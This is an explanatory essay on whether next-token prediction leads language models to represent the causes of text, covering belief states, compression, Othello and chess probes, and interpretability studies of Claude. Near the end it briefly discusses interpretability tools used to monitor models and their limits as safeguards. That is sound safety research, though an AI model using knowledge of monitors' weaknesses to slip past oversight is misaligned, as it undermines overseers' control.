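Suppose a text begins "a a". The first writer would begin this way with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance that the first writer is at work is now 0.81/0.82, or 0.988. The correct probability that the next letter is "a" is therefore

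0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.890

A model's expected loss is lowest when its probability equals the correct one, so the best predictor has to give "a" a probability of 0.890 here and 0.110 after "b b".

A model that ignores the context can do no better than assign each letter a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A model given the writer's identity from the start would have a mean loss of 0.325. The best predictor without that information also begins at 0.693, but its expected loss falls to 0.471 on the second letter and 0.408 on the third, and approaches 0.325 as evidence about the writer builds up.

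The same reasoning applies whenever different causes lead to different continuations and the text so far contains evidence about which cause is at work. In these cases, a predictor that does not use the evidence has a higher expected loss. The first premise is therefore correct if it is limited to causes that affect the text.

### Whether a count of letters represents the writer

A program could make the same predictions without mentioning a writer at all. It would keep a running count that goes up by one for each "a" and down by one for each "b". If the count is k, the odds that the first writer is at work are 9^k to 1, and the best probability for "a" is

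0.1 + 0.8 × 9^k / (9^k + 1)

| Text so far | Count | Chance of the first writer | Best probability for "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| a a | 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| a a b | 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| a a b b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Statisticians call this count a sufficient statistic because it keeps all the information in the text about who the writer is. It discards other details, such as the order of the letters.

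In one sense the count represents the writer, since it carries information about the writer and the program uses it to predict. Each value of the count corresponds to exactly one value of the chance that the first writer is writing, so a program that stored the chance instead would have the same information. But the count also carries information about the letters, and if the first writer has blue eyes and the second has brown eyes, the count carries information about eye colour too. So we can't tell what a state represents just from what it carries information about.

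The same text could also come from a world with only one writer, who keeps the count herself and writes "a" with the probability in the last column of the table. By the chain rule, every text has the same probability in this world as in the world with two writers, so no amount of text would let a predictor work out which world it came from. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require a model of two writers, because a model of one writer who counts would predict just as well.

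The idea of a hidden writer is more useful when the text is more varied. Suppose the two writers also spell differently and sign with different names. After "a a", a good predictor should give a higher probability to the first writer's spelling, and after that spelling it should give a higher probability to more a's. A program could have a separate rule for every pair of clues, but a single state that combines evidence from all of them and affects all the predictions would be more compact. Such a state would act as we'd expect a representation of the writer to act. A researcher could test this by altering the state and seeing whether the predicted letters, spelling and signature all changed together.

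OpenAI researchers found something like this in 2017, in an experiment that Andreas discusses. They trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Many phrases are evidence of a reviewer's opinion, and a single state that combines them and then influences what the network writes is a fairly good candidate for a representation of that opinion, even if it may only be a weighted tally of approving and disapproving phrases.

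### Belief states and causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, gives a general account of what the best predictor must track. It must track a belief state, which is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the hidden states of a process after seeing the text so far. In the example of the two writers, the belief state is (0.5, 0.5) at the start and (0.988, 0.012) after "a a". To update it, the observer multiplies each probability by the chance that the corresponding hidden state would produce the new token, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the hidden state can change between tokens, the update must also allow for that.

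A causal state is a set of past texts that all give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. For example, "a" and "a a b" belong to the same causal state because the count is 1 after both. The name is misleading, since causal states are defined only in terms of prediction. The world with two writers and the world with one writer who counts have the same causal states, even though different causes produce their text.

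A next-token predictor needs to track more than the probabilities for the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1), and an observer starts watching at an unknown point. If the first two digits are "0 1", the next digit must be the random one, and a 0 will follow it. If they are "1 0", the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of the pattern. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second, so a predictor that discarded the difference could do worse one token later.

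This reasoning applies strictly to a network that carries forward only its internal state. A transformer can look back at the whole text at every step, so it could ignore the difference now and recover it when needed. Shai and colleagues accept that the theory is less conclusive for transformers, and they tested it experimentally.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from processes whose hidden states they knew, then fitted a linear map from each network's internal states to the correct belief states. One process has three hidden states, so its belief states can be plotted in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. These points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. When mapped into the triangle, the network's internal states formed the same fractal. It developed gradually during training, and it still appeared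 when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which belief states went with which texts, the map put every point near the centre of the triangle.

Another process produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. This makes it a better test of whether a network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The belief states were spread across several layers, and the final layer alone did not represent them well.

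These results are good evidence that training on next tokens can produce internal states that track hidden causes. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens. In a board game such as chess or Othello, the belief state is just the position on the board, but Shai and colleagues expect the belief state for ordinary language to have more dimensions than a network's internal state. A language model could then hold only a compressed version, and the experiments didn't measure how good that version would be. Shai and colleagues also read the internal states without altering them, and did not test whether the networks update them as the theory describes.

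### Prediction as compression

People often make this argument in terms of compression. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), Mahoney proposed in 1999 that the test of artificial intelligence should be how accurately a system predicts the next character, because better prediction requires understanding the text. He also noted that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it.

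*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the equivalence using arithmetic coding. This method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first token. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part in proportion to the probabilities for the second token, and so on. With the best predictor for the two writers, "a" leaves the interval from 0 to 0.5, "a a" leaves 0 to 0.41, and "a a a" leaves 0 to 0.365. The width of the interval equals the probability the model gives to the text so far.

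The program then writes down a binary number that identifies the final interval, and anyone who has the same model can recover the text from it. The number is about −log₂(width) bits long, which is the model's total loss on the text in bits. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the code by the same amount. A text of 1,000 letters by one of the two writers would take 1,000 bits without a model, but about 470 with the best predictor.

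Delétang and colleagues applied the method to Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of greyscale photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for audio. Chinchilla had evidently learned something more general than facts about words. But neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so an ability to continue patterns would help a great deal with photographs even if the model could not recognise what they showed.

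These figures also leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but with the weights included, the total was about 14 times the size of the original. Good compression suggests that a model has found what produced the data only if the model isn't a huge list of special cases. But a gigabyte is a tiny sample, and Llama 2 is much smaller than the text it was trained on.

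Learning to compress data might lead a model to the data's causes, because the shortest description of some data can be the program that produced it. For example, a short program can print a million digits of π. The Solomonoff predictor, an idealised case, takes a weighted average of the predictions of all possible programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Its total loss on any text is at most the loss of any one program plus that program's length in bits. If a 1,000-bit program describes how a text came about, the Solomonoff predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than someone who had that program from the start, however long the text is.

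No computer can run the Solomonoff predictor. Related results allow for limits on computing time, but *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes these as idealised too, and says they do not yet give guarantees for actual language models.

### When predicting is harder than writing

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as with the factors of 8,633. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives other examples. Anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but a predictor would have to know an extraordinary amount about that person to give the fourth word a probability of even 20%. People make mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to work out which mistakes they are likely to make. People may also spend days on a text, while a model has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token.

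Shai and colleagues make the same point mathematically. Their process with two random bits needs only five hidden states to produce its text, but the best predictor has to distinguish 36 belief states, because even someone who knows exactly how the process works has to infer what state it is in.

Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Some commenters objected that the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to what a real system will achieve. But this objection does not refute the narrower claim that next-token training can keep favouring better models of a text's causes after a network has matched the ability of the people who wrote it.

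The difference between predicting and writing is also a problem for the claim that trained models come close to the best predictor. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, each line of a list gives a scrambled text followed by the original. The list is easy to write because the writer can choose each text first and then scramble it, but a predictor reads the scrambled version first and would have to unscramble it to predict the original.

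Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved a general result of this kind in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. They consider texts made of 2n random-looking bits, which a program generates from a random n-bit seed, followed by the seed itself. A compressor can store only the n-bit seed and rebuild the whole text from it. An efficient next-token predictor reads the random-looking part first and can't work backwards to the seed, so for long enough texts its total loss is almost 2n bits or more. If the seed came first, a predictor that had learned the program could predict the rest of the text with no further loss.

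The proof assumes, as cryptographers widely believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If they exist, a text can have a short, simple cause that no practical next-token predictor could exploit. Mazor and colleagues also showed that prediction is equivalent, to within 2 bits per text, to a restricted kind of compression whose codes keep the texts in alphabetical order. Arithmetic coding meets this restriction, but storing the seed doesn't. A good predictor therefore always gives a good compressor, but the reverse isn't always true.

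Scrambled codes are rare in ordinary writing, since most people write to be understood. A more common obstacle is that many causes affect only a few tokens, so modelling them hardly changes the mean loss. The murderer's name at the end of Sutskever's novel might be one token in 100,000. A model might also guess the name by learning that novelists rarely choose the most obvious suspect, which is a fact about the text's causes but not about the clues. Training would be more likely to teach a model about the characters' motives, which help predict what they say and do throughout the book.

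The second premise is therefore more plausible for some causes than for others. The language an author is writing in affects almost every token, and so does the author's attitude in a product review. A model that missed either would make much worse predictions. Andreas gives an example of a subtler failure. A 2022 version of GPT-3 had to continue a sentence whose narrator said she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, and it wrote that her mother had always made it for her as a child. The grammar was perfect, but no author with consistent beliefs would have written it.

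### What a predictor can discard

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) object that successful pretraining produces a representation that contains as much information as possible about the next token and as little as possible about anything else, including the meaning of sentences. If so, pretraining might not lead a model to represent what caused a text.

The two-writer example shows why this doesn't follow. The smallest state sufficient for perfect prediction there is the count, which corresponds exactly to the chance that each writer is at work. A network can therefore discard everything irrelevant to prediction and still keep all the evidence about the writer. Next-token training can also favour states that help to predict much later tokens. In a transformer, later positions draw on the internal states of earlier ones, so an early state that helps with a later prediction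 lowers the loss. In the experiment with random bits, the network kept differences that had no effect on its next prediction.

Soatto and colleagues go further and say that a pretrained model contains no meaning, but this claim depends on how they define meaning. They define a meaning as a set of complete sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent, and they hold that the classifier has to come from outside the text, such as from human judgement. A model could contain no meaning in this sense and still represent who wrote a text or what they were trying to do.

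Their objection is stronger when limited to the last layer. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) analyses the final internal state as a set of coordinates for the next-token distribution. This state and a vector for each token in the vocabulary together determine the model's probabilities, and the state doesn't need to contain any other information.

Accurate prediction leaves some structure in the vectors that represent tokens. Wang proved that, under certain conditions, tokens that appear in similar contexts have vectors that are close together, provided the tokens are common enough. The proof covers an idealised case with unlimited data. In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, the distances between the groups' vectors had a correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, even though the training text had no labels showing which group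 each token belonged to.

### Prediction and intervention

A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but moving its needle by hand won't bring rain. A predictor could learn the first fact without learning the second. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) separates three kinds of causal question. The first is about causal relations that a text states or implies, such as frost killing the tomatoes. The second is about interventions, such as what would happen if the gardener covered the plants tonight. The third is about counterfactuals, such as whether the tomatoes would have survived if she had covered them yesterday.

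In the letter-writer example, suppose someone has written "a a", and an editor changes it to "b b" before the next letter. If the text comes from one of two writers with fixed habits, the change doesn't affect whoever is writing, and the chance of another "a" is still 0.890. If there is one writer who goes by the count, she sees two b's and writes "a" with probability 0.110. Both cases produce exactly the same texts when nobody interferes, so a model could predict those texts perfectly and still be wrong about the effect of the editor's change.

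Soatto and colleagues, like Shanahan, point out that a model with only text can't check its words against the world. A robot that identifies something in an image as a chair can test this by trying to sit on it, but a text-only model can only compare sentences with other sentences.

One reply is that much text describes experiments. Suppose some of the texts include a note saying that the editor changed "a a" to "b b", followed by what the writer did next. The two worlds now produce different texts, and a model has to get the effect of the change right to predict them. Ordinary writing contains many such notes. Medical papers report what happened to patients given a drug and to those given a placebo, and programmers describe what a program did after they changed a line.

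This reply refutes the claim that a model trained only on text can learn nothing but correlations. It doesn't show that such a model will generally be right about interventions. The training text may be skewed, because successful experiments are more likely to be published than failed ones. The model could also learn the reported results one by one without learning anything that applies to untried experiments. To find out whether it has learned more than that, researchers would need to test it on interventions whose results don't appear in its training text.

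Text can also contain indirect evidence about things the model has never encountered. In his conversation with Huang, Sutskever said that a network that has never seen anything can learn from text that red is more like orange than like blue. He accepts that it would learn such things much more slowly from text than from images, but sees this as a difference in efficiency. His view is reasonable for facts that people often write about, but less convincing for physical skills and sensations that nobody has put into words.

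### From causes to meaning

The last premise, that representing the causes of a text is a form of understanding it, is too strong. A barometer carries information about air pressure but doesn't understand the weather. The premise is more plausible for a model that represents many connected causes and can use them in new tasks. Andreas gives the example of Pat, who is watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. Given a prompt in which Pat was a physicist, a GPT-3 model wrote that she expected them to fall at the same rate. Given one in which she had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that she expected the ball to land first, and explained why she was wrong. To do this reliably, a model would need to keep what Pat believes separate from what is true.

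An author's intent is a latent cause of the text, so inferring it can help predict the text whenever it affects what the author writes. A text-only learner might therefore learn about the intent behind a text, which Bender and Koller claim it can't do. This wouldn't give the learner intentions of its own. Andreas accepts this, and says only that language models can simulate people who have intentions.

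*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that one part of meaning, entailment, can be worked out from a perfect predictor's probabilities, given certain assumptions about speakers. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Ann has a red car" entails "Ann has a car". The most important assumption about speakers is that they avoid saying what their listeners can already infer. Such a speaker would have as little reason to add "Ann has a car" after "Ann has a red car" as to say the same sentence twice, so an unusually low probability for the second sentence is a sign of entailment.

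In a 2024 follow-up, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill and another group of colleagues tried a similar test on real language models. The models' probabilities reflected entailment well above chance, though not perfectly, but in the opposite direction to the one the original theory predicted. The researchers suggest that the theory had not allowed for how often people repeat themselves, sum up what they have said or spell out what follows from it.

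## Evidence of world models inside trained predictors

Researchers examine a network's internal states to find out what it has learned, because they can't infer this from arguments about the best possible predictor. A transformer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer, and researchers use two main tests to determine what these numbers represent.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a feature from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of which room a box is in. She runs the model on thousands of stories, records its activations and trains a probe to predict the room from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the model had only two activations, the probe might subtract the second from the first and output "kitchen" when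 the result is positive and "garage" when it is negative.

In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as it should if the model uses the feature. For example, the researcher could swap the 3 and the 1 partway through the model's calculation. The probe would then give −2, or "garage", although the story still puts the box in the kitchen. If the model then continues "She fetched the box from the" with "garage", it was using those activations to keep track of the box.

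### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can succeed by computing the information it is meant to detect. If a network stored only the list of moves in a game, for example, a powerful enough probe could work out the position from that list. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and they run the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison. Probes on random networks can be surprisingly accurate, because almost any calculation preserves some information about the input.

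The network might also contain the information without using it. The noise of a car engine carries information about the car's speed, but muffling the noise doesn't slow the car down. Only an intervention can show that the information affects the output.

Interventions can mislead too. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare interpretability research with a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They note that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An intervention is most convincing when the feature implies a specific change in the output that damage to the network would be unlikely to cause. Board games suit this test because the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal when a piece changes.

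### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a row of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to know its current colour.

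Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C5", with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, and nothing in the tokens showed that C4 is next to C5.

On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time, even in games it could not have seen.

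They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. Probes with two layers, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, misclassified only 1.7%. The two-layer probes misclassified at least 25.4% on the random network, so the extra layer alone does not explain their accuracy on the trained one.

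For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose one square and, without changing the list of moves, adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc there as the other colour. They did this at every layer from the fourth upwards, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten choices and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing.

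After the edits, the network's choices averaged 0.12 mistakes per position when Li and colleagues judged them against the edited board. The unedited network's choices averaged 2.68 mistakes against the same board. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce. The network can't have memorized which moves to make in such positions, because they never appeared in its training.

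### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's representation of the board was linear, contrary to what Li and colleagues had concluded. They looked for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than for its colour. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, whatever their colour. Linear probes trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" got 99.6% of squares right, while linear probes for black, white and empty got no more than 75.0%.

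Suppose an activation is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turns +1 means a black disc, and on White's turns it means a white one, so no fixed weight can turn this activation into a colour. This would also fit the 75% figure. About half the squares are full over an average game, so a probe that could tell full squares from empty ones but had to guess the colours would be right roughly three quarters of the time. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers were looking for the wrong feature.

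A linear representation is also easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine" to the activations to change an opponent's disc into the player's own in the model's representation of the board, or the vector for "empty" to remove a disc.

| Edit to the board | Mistakes per position without the edit | Mistakes per position with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
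| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the network tracks which squares are empty. Each move is recorded as the square played, and that square stays full for the rest of the game. Attention in the first layer copies a record of the earlier moves to the current position. The probe distinguishes empty squares from full ones with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% after it.

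Nanda and colleagues were less successful at explaining the rest of the network. If it always worked out the board before choosing a move, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its choices late in the game, so it seems to use the board alongside other methods. Later reanalyses of board-game models have found more heuristics.

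The network must work out the position from the whole list of moves at once. Updating the board after every move, as a person would, would take about one layer per move, and the network has eight layers for up to 60 moves. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the "mine" and "yours" probe succeeds even on a network with one layer. Accurate probes are therefore weak evidence that a network models how the board changes, rather than just what is on it. Nanda and colleagues found better evidence that it does, because the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting that information from the activations changed the network's choices roughly as expected, though less precisely than the other edits did.

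The result holds for other networks too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and represented it in similar ways.

### Chess games between people

Random games are unusually thorough training text. Interventions worked poorly on an Othello network trained on games between people, so it was unclear whether models form good representations only when someone generates ideal data for them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there were too few human Othello games. He trained transformers on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many. The networks read each game as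 a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicted the next character.

The larger network, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares on the chessboard, choosing among 13 possibilities for each, compared with 74.7% on a network with random weights. Karvonen then took 5,000 positions and, in each, edited the network's activations to remove a piece it was about to move, leaving the text unchanged. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%, since the unedited network often moved the missing piece. The edits were less precise than in Othello, and in one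 example they also made the network's representation of the other pawns less distinct.

The networks had also learned about the players' skill. The training text didn't include the players' Elo ratings, which measure their strength, but a linear probe could still tell games by players rated under 1550 from games by those rated over 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. Knowing a player's skill helps predict the next move, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position.

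Karvonen tested this representation by adding a vector for high skill to the activations. In ordinary games, this raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the vector lowered it to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the network treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and predicted more weak moves. If so, a test of its play alone would have underestimated what it had learned. The vector may represent something narrower than skill, such as a tendency to avoid blunders, but it affects which moves the network predicts.

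These experiments are strong evidence of understanding as representation, since the networks track the board and use what they track. The evidence for understanding as use in new tasks is much weaker. The edited Othello boards and random chess openings are new situations, but the task is still to continue a game. The experiments did not test Othello-GPT on a different task, such as counting the black discs or identifying who was winning, and it had no way to output an answer.

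### Programs that the text never runs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested something closer to the meaning of a text. They trained a transformer on about a million random programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program came after several examples of the grid before and after the program ran. The text never showed the grid partway through a program.

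Probes could read the intermediate states of the grid from the model's activations, and their accuracy increased during training. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

A probe might have got this result by running the program from a copy of its text stored in the activations. To check, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant, left the text and the model as they were, and trained new probes to read the states that the programs would produce under the new meanings. The programs were just as easy to run either way, so if the activations had stored only the text, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. They did worse, so the activations must have contained information about what the original instructions do. This control doesn't show how the model used that information. To show that, Jin and Rinard would have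 had to edit the states.

The experiment counts against Bender and Koller's condition that developers must equip a learner to recognise unit tests before it can get meaning from them. The pairs of grids served much the same purpose as unit tests, and Jin and Rinard's model had nothing built in to recognise them, yet it learned what the instructions do by predicting tokens. A critic could still say that a program's effect on a grid is a very limited kind of meaning, since both the grid and the program are only symbols.

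### Planning a rhyme

These tests are harder to run on a large language model because nobody knows in advance which features it represents. Anthropic's researchers train a second network to break the model's activations into many features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They then trace which features activate or suppress others on a particular prompt, and use the resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, to choose interventions to try.

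In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. One began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

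Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore chose a possible last word early and wrote the rest of the line to fit it, although it output one token at a time. We might expect next-token training to favour this, since a model that has prepared for a rhyme can better predict the words leading up to it. But the model had also gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show that pretraining alone produced the ability.

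### Knowing when a line is full

Anthropic's study of line breaks is better evidence about next-token prediction, because it examines a skill that matters only for predicting text. Source code, old emails and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict where a line will end, a model needs the width, the number of characters already on the line and the length of the next word. Its input is only a list of token index numbers, so it also has to learn how many characters each token contains.

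*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which lines are limited to 50 characters. The current line has 42 characters and ends in "also called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the line has to break first. A shorter word, such as "tin", would have fitted. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every line width tested, from 15 to 150 characters, and predicted the breaks well by the third line of a text.

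The model represents the number of characters on the line as a position along a curve. The curve extends through many dimensions, but six of them account for 95% of its variation. A straight line would represent 150 different counts poorly, because either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest ones would need enormous activations. The model can also rotate a curve, much as the network that learned modular addition rotated numbers around a circle.

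The model uses a rotation to work out how much room is left on a line. One curve represents the current character count, and another represents the line's width. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads rotate the count curve so that it lines up with the width curve slightly before the end of the line. These heads respond most strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A single head responds similarly whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but the combined responses of several heads that peak at different distances distinguish the two cases.

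Near its final layers, the model represents the room left on the line and the length of the next word along roughly perpendicular directions. It can then determine whether the word fits by which side of a flat boundary the combined state falls on. Gurnee and colleagues tested this rule on real text using only three dimensions. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, the rule would score the correct break higher 91% of the time.

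Interventions confirmed that the model uses its character count. Deleting the dimensions that encode it from an early layer raised the loss substantially only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the state for 42 characters with the average state for another count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues also found "visual illusions", strings of characters that disrupt the counting and lead the model to misjudge the line's length.

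The study also shows that a probe can detect information in a model but give the wrong idea of how the model stores it. A linear probe could predict the number of characters almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the model does not store the count along a straight line. Anyone who relied on the probe alone would have missed how the model compares the count with the width.

Post-training is very unlikely to have taught Claude to predict line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues mention that this was already a distinct skill in a base model with 70 million weights. The width of a line is also a latent cause of the text, since whoever formatted the document chose it. But the model's estimate of that width is approximate, with probes off by about five characters on average, and column width is a very small part of the world.

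The same geometry doesn't appear in every task. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in three open models on four other tasks, including tracking indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found similar curves where the model could get the quantity from nearby tokens. Where it had to combine information from different parts of the text or work out what the text meant, the representations had more dimensions or no clear structure.

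### States that serve several tasks

A world model should be usable for more than one task, but neither the line-break study nor the Othello experiments tested this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing it. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how a small change in a model's internal state would affect the words it is ready to produce. These estimates are used to list the concepts the model could put into words at a given moment, including ones that never appear in its output.

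Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) found that Claude can report the contents of a small set of its internal states when asked, and can change them when told to think about something. Claude can report much less about the rest of its internal processing. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* adds that these states are causally involved in multi-step reasoning. For example, to work out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model would need to get to "spider" without writing it down.

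This is the best evidence here for understanding in the sense of being able to use what is learned in new tasks, because the same representation of a spider could help the model answer a question, report what it was considering or take another step in an argument. It is less clear where the ability came from. These states emerged during training without Anthropic's researchers designing them, but Claude's training included much more than next-token prediction, so a critic of next-token prediction could accept the whole result and credit it to post-training. To answer that objection, researchers would need to find similar states in a base model.

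The lens is also still changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in a text add enough noise to spoil the lens's readings. A version that mostly discards those positions was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

Board games have complete rules, so a researcher can calculate the correct position after any sequence of moves and check a probe's output against it. Nobody can list everything a reader of a newspaper article should represent, and a probe can find only the features that someone thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues began their study of line breaks with probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model didn't represent separately. They succeeded after using attribution graphs to identify the quantities it did use.

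Attribution graphs leave out a lot as well. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph describes only one prompt, and the model might use another method on the next. The rhyme and line-break results show that a large predictor can contain plans and counts, but they don't show how much of its behaviour depends on such representations and how much on shortcuts.

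Two of the leading research groups are no longer mainly trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact, but a complete account has proven difficult. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

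In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer some practical support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected individual neurons in open models and used them to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword searches but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Understanding most neurons would not be enough to understand a model, since Othello-GPT's board and Claude's count of characters both depend on many parts of the network working together.

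## How accurate prediction can rest on shallow heuristics

A heuristic is a rule that gives right answers in familiar cases without tracking what makes them right. A large enough collection of heuristics can predict familiar data almost perfectly, so accuracy on such data doesn't show whether a model has a world model. Othello-GPT, for example, predicts legal moves and represents the board, but nobody could have inferred that representation from the predictions alone.

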